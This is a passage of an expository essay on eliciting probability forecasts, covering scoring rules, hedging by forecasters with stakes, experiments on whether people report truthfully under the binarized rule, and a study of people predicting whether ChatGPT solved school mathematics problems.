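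They then ask which rule makes a forecaster most willing to do costly research before she reports, if every payment must lie between zero and one. Someone forecasting ChatGPT's behaviour, for example, might have to pay for trial runs. An optimal rule has a curve with a single kink, at the probability everyone would assign without the research. All reports above that point earn one pair of payments, and all reports below it earn another. If the starting probability is 50%, the rule gives the forecaster the strongest incentive to run the trials but no incentive to reveal whether they raised her estimate to 60% or to 95%.

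All this requires the researcher to know θ, and someone who pays a hundred strangers for their forecasts doesn't know it for any of them. Liu and Saona therefore also work out which payments in money are proper for every θ at once. Apart from reports of complete certainty, there are only two kinds. One ignores the report, and the other pays a higher fixed sum if the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs and a lower one if it doesn't. The second kind, which Kandul and colleagues used to pay for correct guesses in their moon-landing game, reveals only which side of 50% a belief is on.

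## The Blanco experiment on forecasters with a stake in the outcome

Paying in lottery tickets removes the effect of risk aversion only if the forecaster has nothing else to gain or lose from what the AI does. For example, a risk-averse reviewer who gets a bonus when the AI does its task well can hedge by overstating the chance of failure, so that her forecast pays more if she loses the bonus. In *Belief elicitation in experiments*, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010) tested whether students in London and Copenhagen hedged in this way.

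### A reviewer with a ten-dollar bonus

Suppose a reviewer is 70% sure that an AI will complete a task. She earns $10 if it does, and the quadratic rule pays her up to another $10 for her forecast. If she reports a probability r of success, her total income is 20 − 10(1 − r)² dollars after a success and 10 − 10r² dollars after a failure. If she is risk-averse, her best report satisfies the same condition as it would without the $10 stake, except that her income after a success now includes that $10.

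If her satisfaction grows with the square root of her income, this becomes

r/(1 − r) = 7/3 × √[(1 − r²) / (2 − (1 − r)²)],

where 7/3 is her true odds and the square root compares the value of an extra cent after a success with its value after a failure. The solution is r = 0.584. Without the bonus, the 2 under the root becomes a 1, which gives the 65% that risk aversion alone produces. The bonus lowers her report further, to about 58%.

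An honest report would leave her with $19.10 if the AI succeeds and $5.10 if it fails. Reporting 58% leaves her with $18.24 or $6.64, so she gives up 14 cents on average to have $1.54 more when the AI fails. If she instead earned the $10 when the AI failed, perhaps because her job is to find its weaknesses, she would report about 74%. Two reviewers with the same belief but opposite stakes would then seem to disagree by 16 points.

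Lottery tickets make this worse. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, derives the best report under the binarized rule when the forecaster has a stake. Her reported odds are her true odds multiplied by

(satisfaction gained from the prize after a success)/(satisfaction gained from the prize after a failure).

Winning a $10 prize takes the reviewer from $10 to $20 if the AI succeeds, and from nothing to $10 if it fails. On the square-root scale these gains are 1.31 and 3.16, so she reports 49%. She wants more insurance than under the quadratic rule because the binarized rule may leave her with nothing after a failure, whereas the quadratic rule guarantees her several dollars.

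### Why a report cannot separate a belief from a stake

Both formulas multiply the forecaster's odds by a ratio that depends on how much she values money in each outcome, and the researcher sees only the product. Under the quadratic rule, a reviewer who believes 70% and has a bonus could report 58%, and so could an equally cautious reviewer who believes 61% and has no bonus.

Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler's *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988) showed that a forecaster's outside stakes in an event can change the probability they state, whether the researcher uses lotteries, scoring rules or promissory notes. These methods therefore need a no-stakes condition, which is that the forecaster's wealth, apart from the payment for the forecast, does not depend on the event.

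Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, prove that a bonus paid if the event happens lowers the report of every risk-averse forecaster, under every proper scoring rule that pays in money. She reports her true belief only if doing so would give her the same total income whether or not the event happens. Under a $10 quadratic rule with a bonus of B dollars, that belief is (10 − B)/20. With a $5 bonus it is 25%, so she overstates lower probabilities and understates higher ones. With a $10 bonus it is zero, so she understates every probability.

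The distortion can be more severe if she also chooses the size of her stake. Suppose she can bet on the AI, gaining k dollars for each dollar she bets if it succeeds and losing her bet if it fails. Armantier and Treich find that, over a range of beliefs, she bets some but not all of her money and always reports a probability of 1/(1 + k). If k is 1, for example, she reports 50% throughout this range. As she grows more confident within the range, she bets more but doesn't change her forecast, so the forecast reflects the terms of the bet and reveals almost nothing about her belief.

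### Paying for one task chosen at random

A researcher who controls both payments has a simple remedy, which is to toss a coin and pay either the bonus or the forecast. The reviewer's expected utility is then

½[p · u(10) + (1 − p) · u(0)] + ½[p · u(10 − 10(1 − r)²) + (1 − p) · u(10 − 10r²)].

Her report appears only in the second bracket, so she faces the same problem as she would without a bonus and again reports 65%. If the researcher also pays for the forecast in lottery tickets, she reports 70%. Doubling both payments makes up for the chance that either goes unpaid.

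Experimenters had long used such draws to pay for one of several choices between lotteries. In *Incentives in Experiments* (2018), Healy, Azrieli and Chambers show that the method requires monotonicity, which means that people never choose a dominated gamble. If the coin can lead to either of two tasks, replacing a person's choice in one task with an option she likes better must make the whole gamble better for her. They prove that when monotonicity is the only assumption, paying for one randomly chosen task is essentially the only incentive-compatible method. Paying for every task is justified under a different condition, that the options a person would choose in each task separately also form the combination she likes best. Hedging violates that condition, because the bonus makes a lower forecast more attractive.

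### What Blanco and colleagues did

The first experiment took place at Royal Holloway, University of London, with 60 students in groups of ten. They played a two-person game in which the first player could either end the game with 10 points each or trust the second player. If the second player then cooperated, both got 14 points, and if not, the second player got 17 and the first got 7.

Each student first decided what to do as second player, then guessed how many of the other nine had chosen to cooperate, and finally decided whether to trust as first player. The guess earned up to 15 points under a quadratic rule. In the hedging-prone version, 30 students earned money for both the game and the guess. In the hedging-proof version, the other 30 earned money for only one of the two, chosen by a fair draw, and each point was worth twice as much.

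A student who hedged would trust more readily and guess that fewer others would cooperate, so that the guess paid well if trust turned out badly. Blanco and colleagues found neither pattern. Sixteen students trusted in the hedging-prone version and 17 in the hedging-proof one, and they guessed on average that 6.13 and 6.18 of the nine others, respectively, would cooperate. In a questionnaire afterwards, nobody mentioned hedging, although 17 of the 60 students said they had made their guess less extreme than their actual belief to reduce risk. These 17 managed risk within the guessing task but didn't connect it with the decision to trust.

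In a 2008 version of the paper, before they ran the second experiment, Blanco and colleagues wrote that their results "instill confidence" in existing studies. But the incentive to hedge in this game was weak, because students with typical attitudes to risk would benefit from hedging only over a narrow range of beliefs.

The second experiment, in Copenhagen, made hedging as easy to see as possible. Two students each chose X or Y. If they chose the same letter, both got nothing. If they chose differently, the one with X got 16 points and the one with Y got 14. Each also guessed the other's choice and rated their confidence on a five-step scale. A guess made with the highest confidence earned 15 points if right and nothing if wrong. A student who chose X could therefore earn either 31 points or nothing by guessing Y with the highest confidence, but was certain of 15 or 16 by guessing X with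 the same confidence.

| | Both tasks paid | One task paid at random |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 40 | 74 |
| Choice and strong guess that insure each other | 13 (32.5%) | 12 (16.2%) |
| Explained the hedge in the questionnaire | 15 (37.5%) | 2 (2.7%) |
| Did both | 11 (27.5%) | 0 |

If the payment method made no difference, a gap as large as that between 32.5% and 16.2% would arise by chance about 5% of the time, so the choices alone are modest evidence. The questionnaires are more convincing because 11 of the 13 apparent hedgers who were paid for both tasks explained what they were doing, while none of the 12 who were paid for one task did.

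Some students saw the hedge but preferred to gamble on the larger sum. Others expected their partner to hedge by choosing X, so they chose Y and confidently guessed that the partner would choose X. Their guesses may have been sincere, but the payment scheme had changed the behaviour they were predicting. This could happen with AI too if people's actions affect the result. For example, a forecaster who expects the engineers supervising a model to change how they use it because of their own side bets will forecast a different success rate.

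Hedging also depended on what other options people had. In another version, 28 students could choose a safe guess with a guaranteed payment. Hedging almost disappeared, even though it would have served a risk-averse student better than the safe guess. People apparently stopped looking for other ways to avoid risk once they had found an easy one.

Random payment reduced hedging in Copenhagen, but did not remove every choice that looked like it. Many of the 12 students in the last column seem to have been guessing or confused. But four understood the procedure and wanted to be right in exactly one task, so that they had a known 50% chance of being paid. This makes sense for someone who is ambiguity-averse, meaning she prefers known odds to unknown ones. It breaks monotonicity, because she accepts a worse option in one task to make the overall odds more certain. *Randomize at your own Risk*,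 an experimental paper on this problem, concludes that about half of ambiguity-averse participants combined their choices in this way and the other half treated each choice separately. This seems likely to occur in forecasts about a new AI system, which may have no track record.

### Larger stakes in Burkina Faso

Armantier and Treich tested stakes more directly in Ouagadougou in 2009, where their budget allowed payments that were large by local standards. Their 301 participants, all current or former university students, made forecasts for 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, with true probabilities from 3% to 90%. In the basic version, a quadratic rule paid up to 4,000 CFA francs, then about nine dollars. Two other groups also received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event occurred.

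The bonuses lowered the reports for most events with a probability above 25%, and the larger bonus generally lowered them more. They had no obvious effect on reports for the least likely events. The shift was in the direction the theory predicts, but smaller. With the 2,000-franc bonus, reports should have been too high for true probabilities below 25% and too low for those above it, but the actual crossing point was significantly different.

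Two more groups received 2,000 francs for each event and could bet any part of it on the event happening. A winning bet returned twice the amount in one group and four times in the other. Participants bet more on likely events but stated lower probabilities for them than people who couldn't bet. The more they bet on an event, the more biased their report tended to be. Their reports became less sensitive to the true probability, but weren't completely flat over the part of the range where the theory predicts they would be.

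The two studies are reasonably consistent. People overlook a hedge when they have to work it out across several tasks, but use one when the design makes it obvious. A reviewer who gets a bonus for the same success she is forecasting is closer to the second situation.

### Stakes outside the study

The coin toss works because it can cancel the bonus. It cannot cancel a salary or a shareholding. Suppose the reviewer's $10 comes from her employer, whatever happens in the study. If the coin selects the forecast, she still has the $10 after a success, and her expected utility is

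½[p · u(10) + (1 − p) · u(0)] + ½[p · u(20 − 10(1 − r)²) + (1 − p) · u(10 − 10r²)].

The second bracket is now the original problem with the bonus included, so she reports 58%, just as she would without the coin. The coin only reduces her chance of being paid for the forecast.

The same applies to larger sums. Suppose an engineer has $100,000 in savings and owns shares that will gain $50,000 if a model passes a test. If the payment for her forecast is tiny compared with these amounts, the ratio in the formula is close to √(100,000/150,000), or 0.82. If she believes the model has a 70% chance of passing, she reports about 66% under both the quadratic and the binarized rule. A researcher who knew her savings, her shares and her attitude to risk could easily correct for this. Researchers usually know none of these, and employees who forecast their own company's model may have such stakes without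 disclosing them.

Some stakes are not financial. Tsakas lists self-image, the wish to appear truthful, and what political scientists call cheerleading, in which people state a probability to show which side they are on. These motives can raise or lower the reported probability. An engineer who is proud of a model may overstate its chances even though hedging would lead her to understate them, and the researcher sees only the net result.

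### Other remedies

The most direct alternative is to ask someone without a stake. Blanco and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Haruvy, Lahav and Noussair, who compared traders in an artificial asset market with observers paid only for accurate predictions. The two groups' predictions did not differ significantly in accuracy. With AI, though, the people who know most about a model often work for the company that built it. Armantier and Treich add that someone without a stake may have had little reason to learn about the subject beforehand, and might still acquire a stake by betting after she makes her forecast.

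The researcher could also pay the bonus on one run of the AI and ask for a forecast of another. This helps if the runs are independent. But if the reviewer thinks the AI will either always succeed or always fail, a forecast of the second run insures her against losing the bonus just as well as a forecast of the first would.

Experimenters often make the payment for the forecast small compared with the other payments. Blanco and colleagues say this may reduce hedging but cannot rule it out, and it makes hedging worse for the reviewer in the example. If the quadratic rule pays at most $1 while her bonus stays at $10, she reports 40% instead of 58%. She would have so little money after a failure that each cent of insurance is worth more to her. If the rule pays up to $100, she reports 64%, close to the 65% she would give without a bonus. The bonus has to be small compared with the rest of her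 money. If she also counts $100 of savings, she reports about 69% whether the rule pays up to $1 or up to $10.

The researcher could also pay nothing for accuracy, so that participants can't use their forecasts to hedge. In one of Armantier and Treich's groups, participants imagined payments ten times the basic ones but received a flat fee. Their reports were less biased than those of participants paid for accuracy, but noisier. That group had no stake in the events, so the result doesn't show how people with a stake would answer. Blanco and colleagues warn that participants who aren't paid for accuracy may adjust their stated beliefs to justify their own behaviour.

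Tsakas proposes keeping the usual payment and adding one question that reveals the direction of any misreporting. It requires something the researcher can do to make the event more likely, such as giving the AI a hint. After making her forecast under the binarized rule, the reviewer chooses between two coin tosses:

- Heads, she wins the prize and the AI gets the hint. Tails, she gets neither.
- Heads, she wins the prize and the AI gets no hint. Tails, the AI gets the hint and she gets no prize.

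The AI gets the hint half the time under either choice, so the reviewer can't use her choice to help it. The choices differ only in whether the prize comes when success is more likely or less likely. The reviewer with the bonus values the prize more after a failure, so she picks the second. Tsakas proves that anyone who strictly prefers the second has reported too low a probability, anyone who strictly prefers the first has reported too high a one, and anyone who is indifferent has told the truth. The result also holds for hidden shares and private hopes, provided the researcher picks either the forecast or the coin toss at random, pays only for that one, and gives the hint only if the coin toss is picked.

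The test shows the direction of the error but not its size, so a researcher can't use it to correct a report of 49% back to 70%. The forecaster must also have no feelings about the hint beyond its effect on the AI's chances, which rules out an engineer who regards hints as cheating. The researcher must be able to influence the event, which is easy for a task the AI will attempt tomorrow but impossible for runs already recorded. Tsakas gives a proof but no experiment, so it is unclear whether people asked to compare two such coin tosses would choose as the theory predicts.

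## The Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tests of whether people respond truthfully

For both the binarized rule and Tsakas's coin tosses, it takes an experiment to find out whether people actually give the answer that has been proved to pay best. At the University of Pittsburgh, Danz and colleagues paid every participant in their main experiment by the binarized rule and varied only how much participants knew about it. If the incentives encourage honesty, people who can see them should report more honestly than people who can't. Instead, the participants who saw them gave nearly twice as many false reports.

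### A question with a known answer

Danz and colleagues distinguished honest reports from distorted ones by asking about an event whose probability they had just announced. Participants saw a red urn and a blue urn and were told the chance that the computer had picked the red one, for example 80%. They then reported how likely it was that the computer had picked red. In that case, anyone who understood the question and wanted the best chance of winning should have answered 80%, which takes no judgement or arithmetic.

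The experimenters counted any other answer as a false report. Some false reports happen because people misread the question. But misreading should be about equally common whatever people know about the payment, so a difference in false reports between groups suggests that the incentives caused it. Hossain and Okui had also used known odds, but to compare two rules. Their experiment could show which rule did better, but not whether seeing either rule made people more honest.

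### What each group knew

The main experiment had 299 participants in five groups of about 60. Over ten rounds, the chance of red was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%, and the prize was $8. Everyone heard that they would have the best chance of winning if they reported their most accurate guess. The groups differed in what else they learned:

- The no-information group heard nothing more about the payment, though they could ask for the details at the end. One of the 60 did.
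- The description group also read how the computer would award the prize, by comparing their report with two random numbers. This version of the binarized rule needs no formula.
- The full-information group read the same description and saw their chances of winning as they moved a slider. At a report of 30%, for instance, they saw a 51% chance if the urn was red and a 91% chance if it was blue. After each round, they learned the urn's colour and the chance they had earned.
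- The calculator group had all of this, plus a tool that combined the two chances into one for any belief and any report.
- The feedback group began with as little as the no-information group, but saw after each round what chance their reports had earned.

The table gives the results for the four groups whose information stayed the same throughout. The last two columns leave out rounds in which the true chance was 50%.

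| Group | False reports, all rounds | False reports, true chance not 50% | Reports moved towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| Description | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Full information | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |

Among participants with full information about the incentives, 85% gave at least one false report. The average false report was off by 17 percentage points, so most were not accidental errors with the slider. When the true chance was 50%, false reports were about equally common in all the groups, at 20% to 26%. The incentives made false reports more common when the true chance was not 50%.

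Danz and colleagues call the resulting pattern centre bias. The evidence for it within the full-information group is suggestive. In the off-centre rounds, 54% of that group's false reports lay between the truth and 50%, while 33% lay between the truth and the nearest extreme. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The comparison between groups gives much stronger evidence. Full information made moves towards 50% about five times as common, while moves towards the nearest extreme rose only from 10.8% to 17.2%, which could easily be chance.

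### Why the figures tempt people

If someone knows that the chance of red is 80% but reports 70%, her chance of winning falls from 96% to 91% if the urn is red and rises from 36% to 51% if it is blue. Risking five points to gain 15 looks attractive unless she remembers that red is four times as likely as blue. The temptation is greater when she is more certain. If the chance of red is 99% and she reports 89%, she loses about one point if the urn is red and gains 19 points if it is blue.

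Some participants described this reasoning afterwards. One wrote that a 50–50 report would give them a 75% chance of the $8 whichever urn came up, and that they had mostly stuck to it because they disliked risk. But attitudes to risk, which the experimenters measured separately with choices between lotteries and sure amounts, did not predict who gave false reports. Risk aversion over money should have no effect when there is only one prize. The remaining explanations are that participants preferred similar chances of winning whichever urn came up, or that they failed to combine the chances for each urn into one overall chance.

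The calculator was meant to separate these two explanations. Danz and colleagues compared the groups' false reports away from 50% and attributed about 38% of those in the full-information group to the task itself, 25% to trouble combining the chances and 37% to some other feature of the incentives. The last two shares are rough because the calculator mainly helped people who scored well on a short test of reflective thinking, so some of the 37% may come from people who had the calculator but could not make use of it.

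In the feedback group, the rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two, as people learned what their reports earned. Most of the late errors were away from the centre, although Danz and colleagues take the rise as further evidence of centre bias. When the true chance was not 50%, 27.5% of the late reports had moved towards the nearest extreme and only 8.7% towards the middle. A likely reason is that people saw only the chance they had earned with the urn that came up. That was usually the likelier urn, for which a more extreme report would have earned more.

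Forecasters of AI behaviour have no announced probability to copy, so it matters whether the effect extends to beliefs that people must work out. In each round, participants also saw two balls drawn from the chosen urn, one after the other, and revised their report after each. Few people calculate such probabilities exactly, so the experimenters counted reports of exactly 50% when the correct answer was well away from 0%, 50% and 100%. In these cases, 11.6% of reports from the full-information group were exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% from the no-information group.

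### Choosing among the bare lotteries

Reporting a probability under the binarized rule amounts to choosing a pair of lotteries. Danz and colleagues also had 162 people choose directly from eleven such pairs, without mentioning beliefs. Every pair had a red ticket and a blue ticket, each with a stated chance of winning $8. Participants knew that the red ticket would count with a probability of 20% (30% in another version), and that otherwise the blue ticket would count.

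When the probability of red is 20%, the best pair gives the red ticket a 36% chance of winning and the blue ticket a 96% chance. It wins 84% of the time overall, against 75% for the pair with equal chances on both tickets. About 51% of participants chose a pair with more even chances than the best one, and 20% chose a pair with less even chances, so at most 30% can have picked the best. When the probability of red was 30%, the figures were 38% and 19%, so at most 43% can have picked the best. These participants had no hint about which choice was right, whereas everyone in the main experiment was told that accuracy pays, but a rule that works through its incentives should not need that hint.

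The two experiments correspond to two conditions that Danz and colleagues propose for behavioural incentive compatibility:

- People who know the incentives report truthfully more often than people who don't.
- Most people who choose directly among the payments that a rule offers pick the one that theory says is best.

Both requirements are weak, since a rule could meet them while many people still misreported. The binarized rule fails both. The quadratic rule paid in money also fails the first. In an online version with 60 people per group, information about the incentives raised the rate of false reports from 25.6% to 39.2%.

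A different scoring formula would not remove the temptation to misreport. Healy points out that a rule can make honesty the best report only if it lets the forecaster trade payoff after one outcome for payoff after the other at her own odds. Under every smooth strictly proper rule, a forecaster whose belief is 80% therefore gains four times as much after a failure as she loses after a success if she reports slightly less. At 99%, she gains 99 times as much. A researcher can only choose how visible to make this trade. A price list hides it, because the forecaster never sees her chances of winning under the two outcomes side by side.

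### How centre bias distorts later results

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether software engineers trust a model more than the general public does. The engineers believe that it has an 80% chance of completing a task, and the public believes 50%. Danz and colleagues estimate that reports in their full-information group moved about 29% of the way to the centre when the true chance was 20% or 80%. If the engineers do the same, their average report is

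0.71 × 80% + 0.29 × 50% = 71%.

The public's reports stay at 50%, so the researcher finds a gap of 21 points instead of 30. If the model succeeds 80% of the time, the engineers also seem to underrate it by nine points, although their beliefs are correct.

A different error arises when the researcher uses reports to explain something else. For example, she may want to know whether engineers delegate more work to the model because they are more confident. Because the reports understate the difference in confidence, adjusting for them removes too little of the difference in delegation, and what remains looks like a separate preference for delegating.

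Danz and colleagues showed both errors by repeating a 2007 study by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund on gender and competition. Participants added numbers for two minutes at a time and chose between a fixed payment per sum and a tournament among four people. They then reported, under the binarized rule, how likely they were to have come first in their group. The analysis covered 142 students. When participants were not given details of the incentives, women rated their chance of coming first 15 points lower than men who had performed equally well, much as in the original study. When they were given the details, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant, mainly because men's reports were closer to the centre.

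The conclusions about competition also changed. Without the details, women were 26 points less likely to enter the tournament, and 15 points less likely once the researchers adjusted for confidence. With the details, the gap was 36 points before the adjustment and 38 after, so a reader of the second analysis would conclude that confidence explains none of it. Danz and colleagues tried to recover the missing gap in confidence from the distorted reports, but could not.

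Many existing results may have this problem. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson reviewed earlier studies that used the binarized rule and found that about 70% had shown participants at least some figures for the incentives.

### Later tests

The replications so far add little new data. Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the data from the Pittsburgh laboratory and confirmed the centre bias. This makes an error in the original analysis less likely, but it cannot show whether other participants would behave the same way.

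Lehmann (2025), in *Replication: Belief elicitation and behavioral incentive compatibility*, registered an experiment that could have done so. Participants would predict five outcomes of the UK National Lottery, whose odds follow from drawing six numbers out of 59. Half the participants would learn how the binarized rule worked. Two further questions would offer the bare lotteries. Lehmann hoped to recruit 140 people at a conference in October 2025 but got eight, too few to settle the matter. The registry entry contains no results.

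Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, applied the information test to Karni's method. In an online experiment with 99 people and known probabilities from 10% to 90%, false reports were again more common among those who saw the full incentives. Within that group, people who correctly answered all four questions about the incentives in a quiz at the end gave false reports about as often as people who had not seen the incentives. The rate among the others was 23 percentage points higher, and their errors tended towards the centre.

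Sun plausibly concludes that confusion causes the misreporting. But careless people are likely both to fail a quiz and to misreport a probability, whether or not they read a page of instructions, so some of the 23 points may reflect carelessness rather than the instructions. Sun also notes that the test with bare lotteries cannot be applied to Karni's method, because that method's random draw prevents the researcher from reducing each report to a simple pair of chances.

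Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review such tests across many experiments in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. They write that the incentives used in the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs also discourage truthful reports.

### Paid and unpaid answers

Everyone in the Pittsburgh experiment could win money for accuracy, so it didn't show whether people would have done better or worse without that incentive. Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, addressed this with 470 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. One group received a flat 20 cents for each part of the study, whatever they reported. The other two groups could win 40 cents per part, one under the binarized rule and the other under Karni's method. Burdea and Woon described the random draws to these two groups in words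 and told them that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning, but did not list the chances for each report.

The first part covered five events with known odds, such as rolls of a die. Reports were exactly correct 59.5% of the time with the flat fee, 61.6% with the binarized rule and 53.6% with Karni's method. The average error was 11 to 13 points in all three groups, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Skill with numbers mattered far more than the payment method, as participants who did poorly on a short test of basic probability were 43 percentage points less likely to give the correct answer. The binarized rule appeared to help participants without a college degree, perhaps because the prize made them try harder.

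Paying people by the binarized rule had a clearer effect on questions without a known probability, such as whether more Americans work in coal than in solar energy. Compared with people on the flat fee, they were 8.5 percentage points less likely to report exactly 50% and 8.8 points more likely to lean towards the correct answer. When they judged whether another participant had answered such a question correctly, they were 13.8 points less likely to report exactly 50%.

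This result and the Pittsburgh results, in which the binarized rule drew people towards 50%, can both hold because the two studies made different comparisons. Danz and colleagues compared paid participants who saw their chances of winning with paid participants who didn't. Burdea and Woon compared paid participants who had only a verbal description with participants whose pay did not depend on accuracy. Someone on a flat fee has little reason to think hard about coal and solar jobs and may settle for 50%. A prize gives her that reason, but seeing her chances of winning then gives her a reason to move back towards 50%.

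The conflict over known probabilities is harder to resolve. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared the binarized rule, Karni's method and unpaid answers. This time, the binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than when accuracy was unpaid. Karni's method also reduced accuracy, but by less. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from the research centre that published the study, people who were good with numbers made smaller errors under Karni's method but had no such advantage under the binarized rule. In the 2021 study, the binarized rule had done slightly better than Karni's method, though the difference could have been chance.

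Laboratory studies are more favourable to payment. Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Belief elicitation*, compared unpaid answers with five paid methods in a two-player game. They found no differences among the paid methods, but paid answers predicted people's own behaviour better than unpaid ones did. Burdea and Woon summarise such studies as finding no difference in accuracy between paid and unpaid answers. Payment can therefore make people's answers more consistent with their actions without making those answers more accurate.

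In a 2021 review, Gary Charness, Uri Gneezy and Vlastimil Rasocha rank methods by complexity, classing Karni's method as "more complex" and the binarized rule as "very complex" (as reported by Burdea and Woon). Complexity is itself a drawback, because people who misunderstand a payment may give worse answers than people who simply answer the question. A simple payment or an unpaid question can therefore work better, even without a proof that answering honestly is the best strategy.

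Burdea and Woon's participants also found the binarized rule and Karni's method harder than a flat fee, but ranked the two methods in the opposite order. On a five-point scale of difficulty, they rated the flat fee 2.4, the binarized rule 3.0 and Karni's method 3.6. The groups paid by the binarized rule or Karni's method took about fifteen minutes to complete the study, compared with twelve for the flat-fee group. The ranking may depend on how the methods are presented, because Burdea and Woon explained the binarized rule without its formula and did not present Karni's method as a list.

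On balance, paying online participants for accuracy does little to improve their answers about simple known odds, and may make them worse. Questions about AI systems are more like the ones about coal and solar energy, because the forecaster has to recall and weigh evidence. For those energy questions, the 2021 results favour a payment with a short explanation.

### What to tell participants

Showing people their chances of winning for every possible report has the weakest record of getting truthful reports. It draws attention to the trade-off between the two outcomes and away from what the forecaster believes, even though it looks like the most transparent choice. Simply telling people that accurate reports give the best chance of winning produced the fewest false reports in Pittsburgh. Adding a verbal description of the draw made no significant difference to the overall rate of false reports.

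Researchers can tell participants that honesty is best for each of them only if this is true of the payment rule in use. It is true of the binarized rule. A researcher who pays money by the quadratic rule can say only that honesty gives the highest average earnings.

Danz and colleagues are uneasy about hiding the rule, even though their results favour hiding it. Researchers pay for forecasts so that the incentives make honesty worthwhile. If people are honest only while they don't know the incentives, the researcher is relying on their trust in her advice, and a flat fee with a polite request for honesty might work as well. The advice also doesn't always work, since even in the no-information group only half of the participants reported the known probability correctly in every round.

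Participants may also work out incentives that are hidden from them. The feedback group learned enough in ten rounds to give many more false reports, so a researcher who collects repeated forecasts should withhold the payment results until the last forecast is in. Researchers who asked people to predict whether ChatGPT would solve mathematics problems also used the binarized rule and hid its details.

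Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precise answers to strengthen the incentive to be truthful. If a company would delay a model's release whenever the risk of some failure exceeded 10%, it could ask only whether the risk is above or below 10%. For other questions, it may be enough to know which outcome a forecaster thinks more likely. If she is 70% sure of success and a correct guess pays a dollar, naming failure costs her 40 cents on average, while misreporting her probability by ten points under the one-dollar quadratic rule costs her one cent. Her answer reveals much less than a probability would, but she can see why she should answer truthfully without understanding a formula.

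A researcher who needs exact probabilities can tell participants that accuracy gives them the best chance of winning the prize, describe the draw in a few sentences and offer the formula to anyone who asks. Participants can then check the claim for themselves, though the Pittsburgh results suggest that few will.

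## Predicting whether ChatGPT will solve a mathematics problem

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) paid 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT had solved a set of school mathematics problems, and 222 others to predict whether a random person had. They used the binarized rule and put its details behind a button, citing Danz and colleagues. They wanted to test for what they call human projection, the tendency to assume that a problem that is hard for people must also be hard for an AI.

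The study used ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 in August 2023. Its results are out of date as a measure of AI ability, since even GPT-4 solved about 95% of the same problems, but they are still useful as evidence about forecasters. The second group makes it easier to tell which results could come from how the researchers asked for forecasts and paid for them.

### One recorded answer per problem

The 414 multiple-choice problems came from TIMSS, an international test for pupils from fourth grade to the end of high school. Dreyfuss and Raux gave the problems to adults online and defined a problem's difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong. They gave ChatGPT each problem once, in a separate prompt. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems and the average person 67%. ChatGPT failed on about a fifth of the problems people found easy and about a fifth of those they found hard.

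Forecasters each saw ten problems from across the range of difficulty. They chose an answer to each problem and stated the "% chance" that ChatGPT had answered it correctly. The group forecasting human performance read the same sentence with "a random participant" in place of "ChatGPT". The researchers told neither group about the other and never mentioned difficulty, so participants had little opportunity to guess what the study was comparing.

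ChatGPT had already answered, so each forecast was about one recorded run that no forecaster could influence. One run is enough to pay people fairly, but not to tell whether ChatGPT would always fail a particular problem or was unlucky once, so the results have to be averages over many problems.

The shared wording also covers two kinds of uncertainty. A forecaster can honestly report 100% for a random participant only if she thinks practically everyone solves the problem, but for ChatGPT she only has to be sure that one system solves it.

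### A tenth of a cent

Participants received $2 for about fifteen minutes and 5 cents for each problem they solved themselves. Each initial forecast could win them another 10 cents. At the end, they saw how ChatGPT, or the other person, had done on one problem and then revised their forecast for a different problem. The revised forecast could win them 30 cents.

Misreporting a forecast by ten points lowered the chance of winning by one percentage point, which cost a participant a tenth of a cent on a first forecast and three tenths of a cent on the updated one. Someone who was ten points off every time would have lost less than one and a half cents in total. The base pay works out at about a tenth of a cent every half-second, so for a participant who valued her time at that rate, correcting a ten-point error would not have been worth a full second.

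Dreyfuss and Raux say they kept the stakes small to afford more participants, and they cite an experiment by Enke and colleagues in which very large stakes did little to reduce mistakes in updating. This is a reasonable defence of the budget. But with stakes this small, the prize can't be what made people honest, so the results depend on participants being willing to answer sincerely for almost no money.

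### What people predicted

The average forecast was 80% for ChatGPT and 64% for people, both close to the actual success rates. However, forecasters misjudged which problems ChatGPT would fail.

| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems | Change per point of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts about people | 85% | 30% | −0.65 |
| People's results | 95% | 21% | −1 |
| Forecasts about ChatGPT | 90% | 65% | −0.32 |
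| ChatGPT's results | about 80% | about 80% | −0.1 |

People's success rate falls by one percentage point for each point of difficulty, because difficulty is defined as the percentage of people who failed. ChatGPT's success rate did not change detectably with difficulty. Forecasters therefore expected too much of ChatGPT on easy problems and too little on hard ones. When a forecast about people was ten points higher, their actual success rate was 5.8 points higher on average. For ChatGPT it was only 0.6 points higher, so the forecasts gave almost no information about which problems it had solved.

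The participants' assumption about how difficulty affects success was a poor guide to ChatGPT but a fair guide to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Dreyfuss and Raux also ran the problems through Bard, and its success fell by about 0.3 points per point of difficulty, close to the slope of −0.32 that participants expected of ChatGPT. Bard did worse overall, though, than they expected ChatGPT to do. An experiment that asked about "AI" without naming a system could not have shown that the assumption fit one chatbot better than the other.

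### What careless answers could explain

Weak incentives mostly make reports noisier or pull them towards some favourite number. Suppose every forecaster in the ChatGPT group reported a weighted average of her true belief (70%) and the number 50 (30%). The slope of the reports against difficulty would then be 0.7 times the slope of the beliefs. If people expected ChatGPT to do equally well on all problems, their reports would still be flat. Carelessness unrelated to difficulty can therefore weaken the slope of −0.32 but can't create it.

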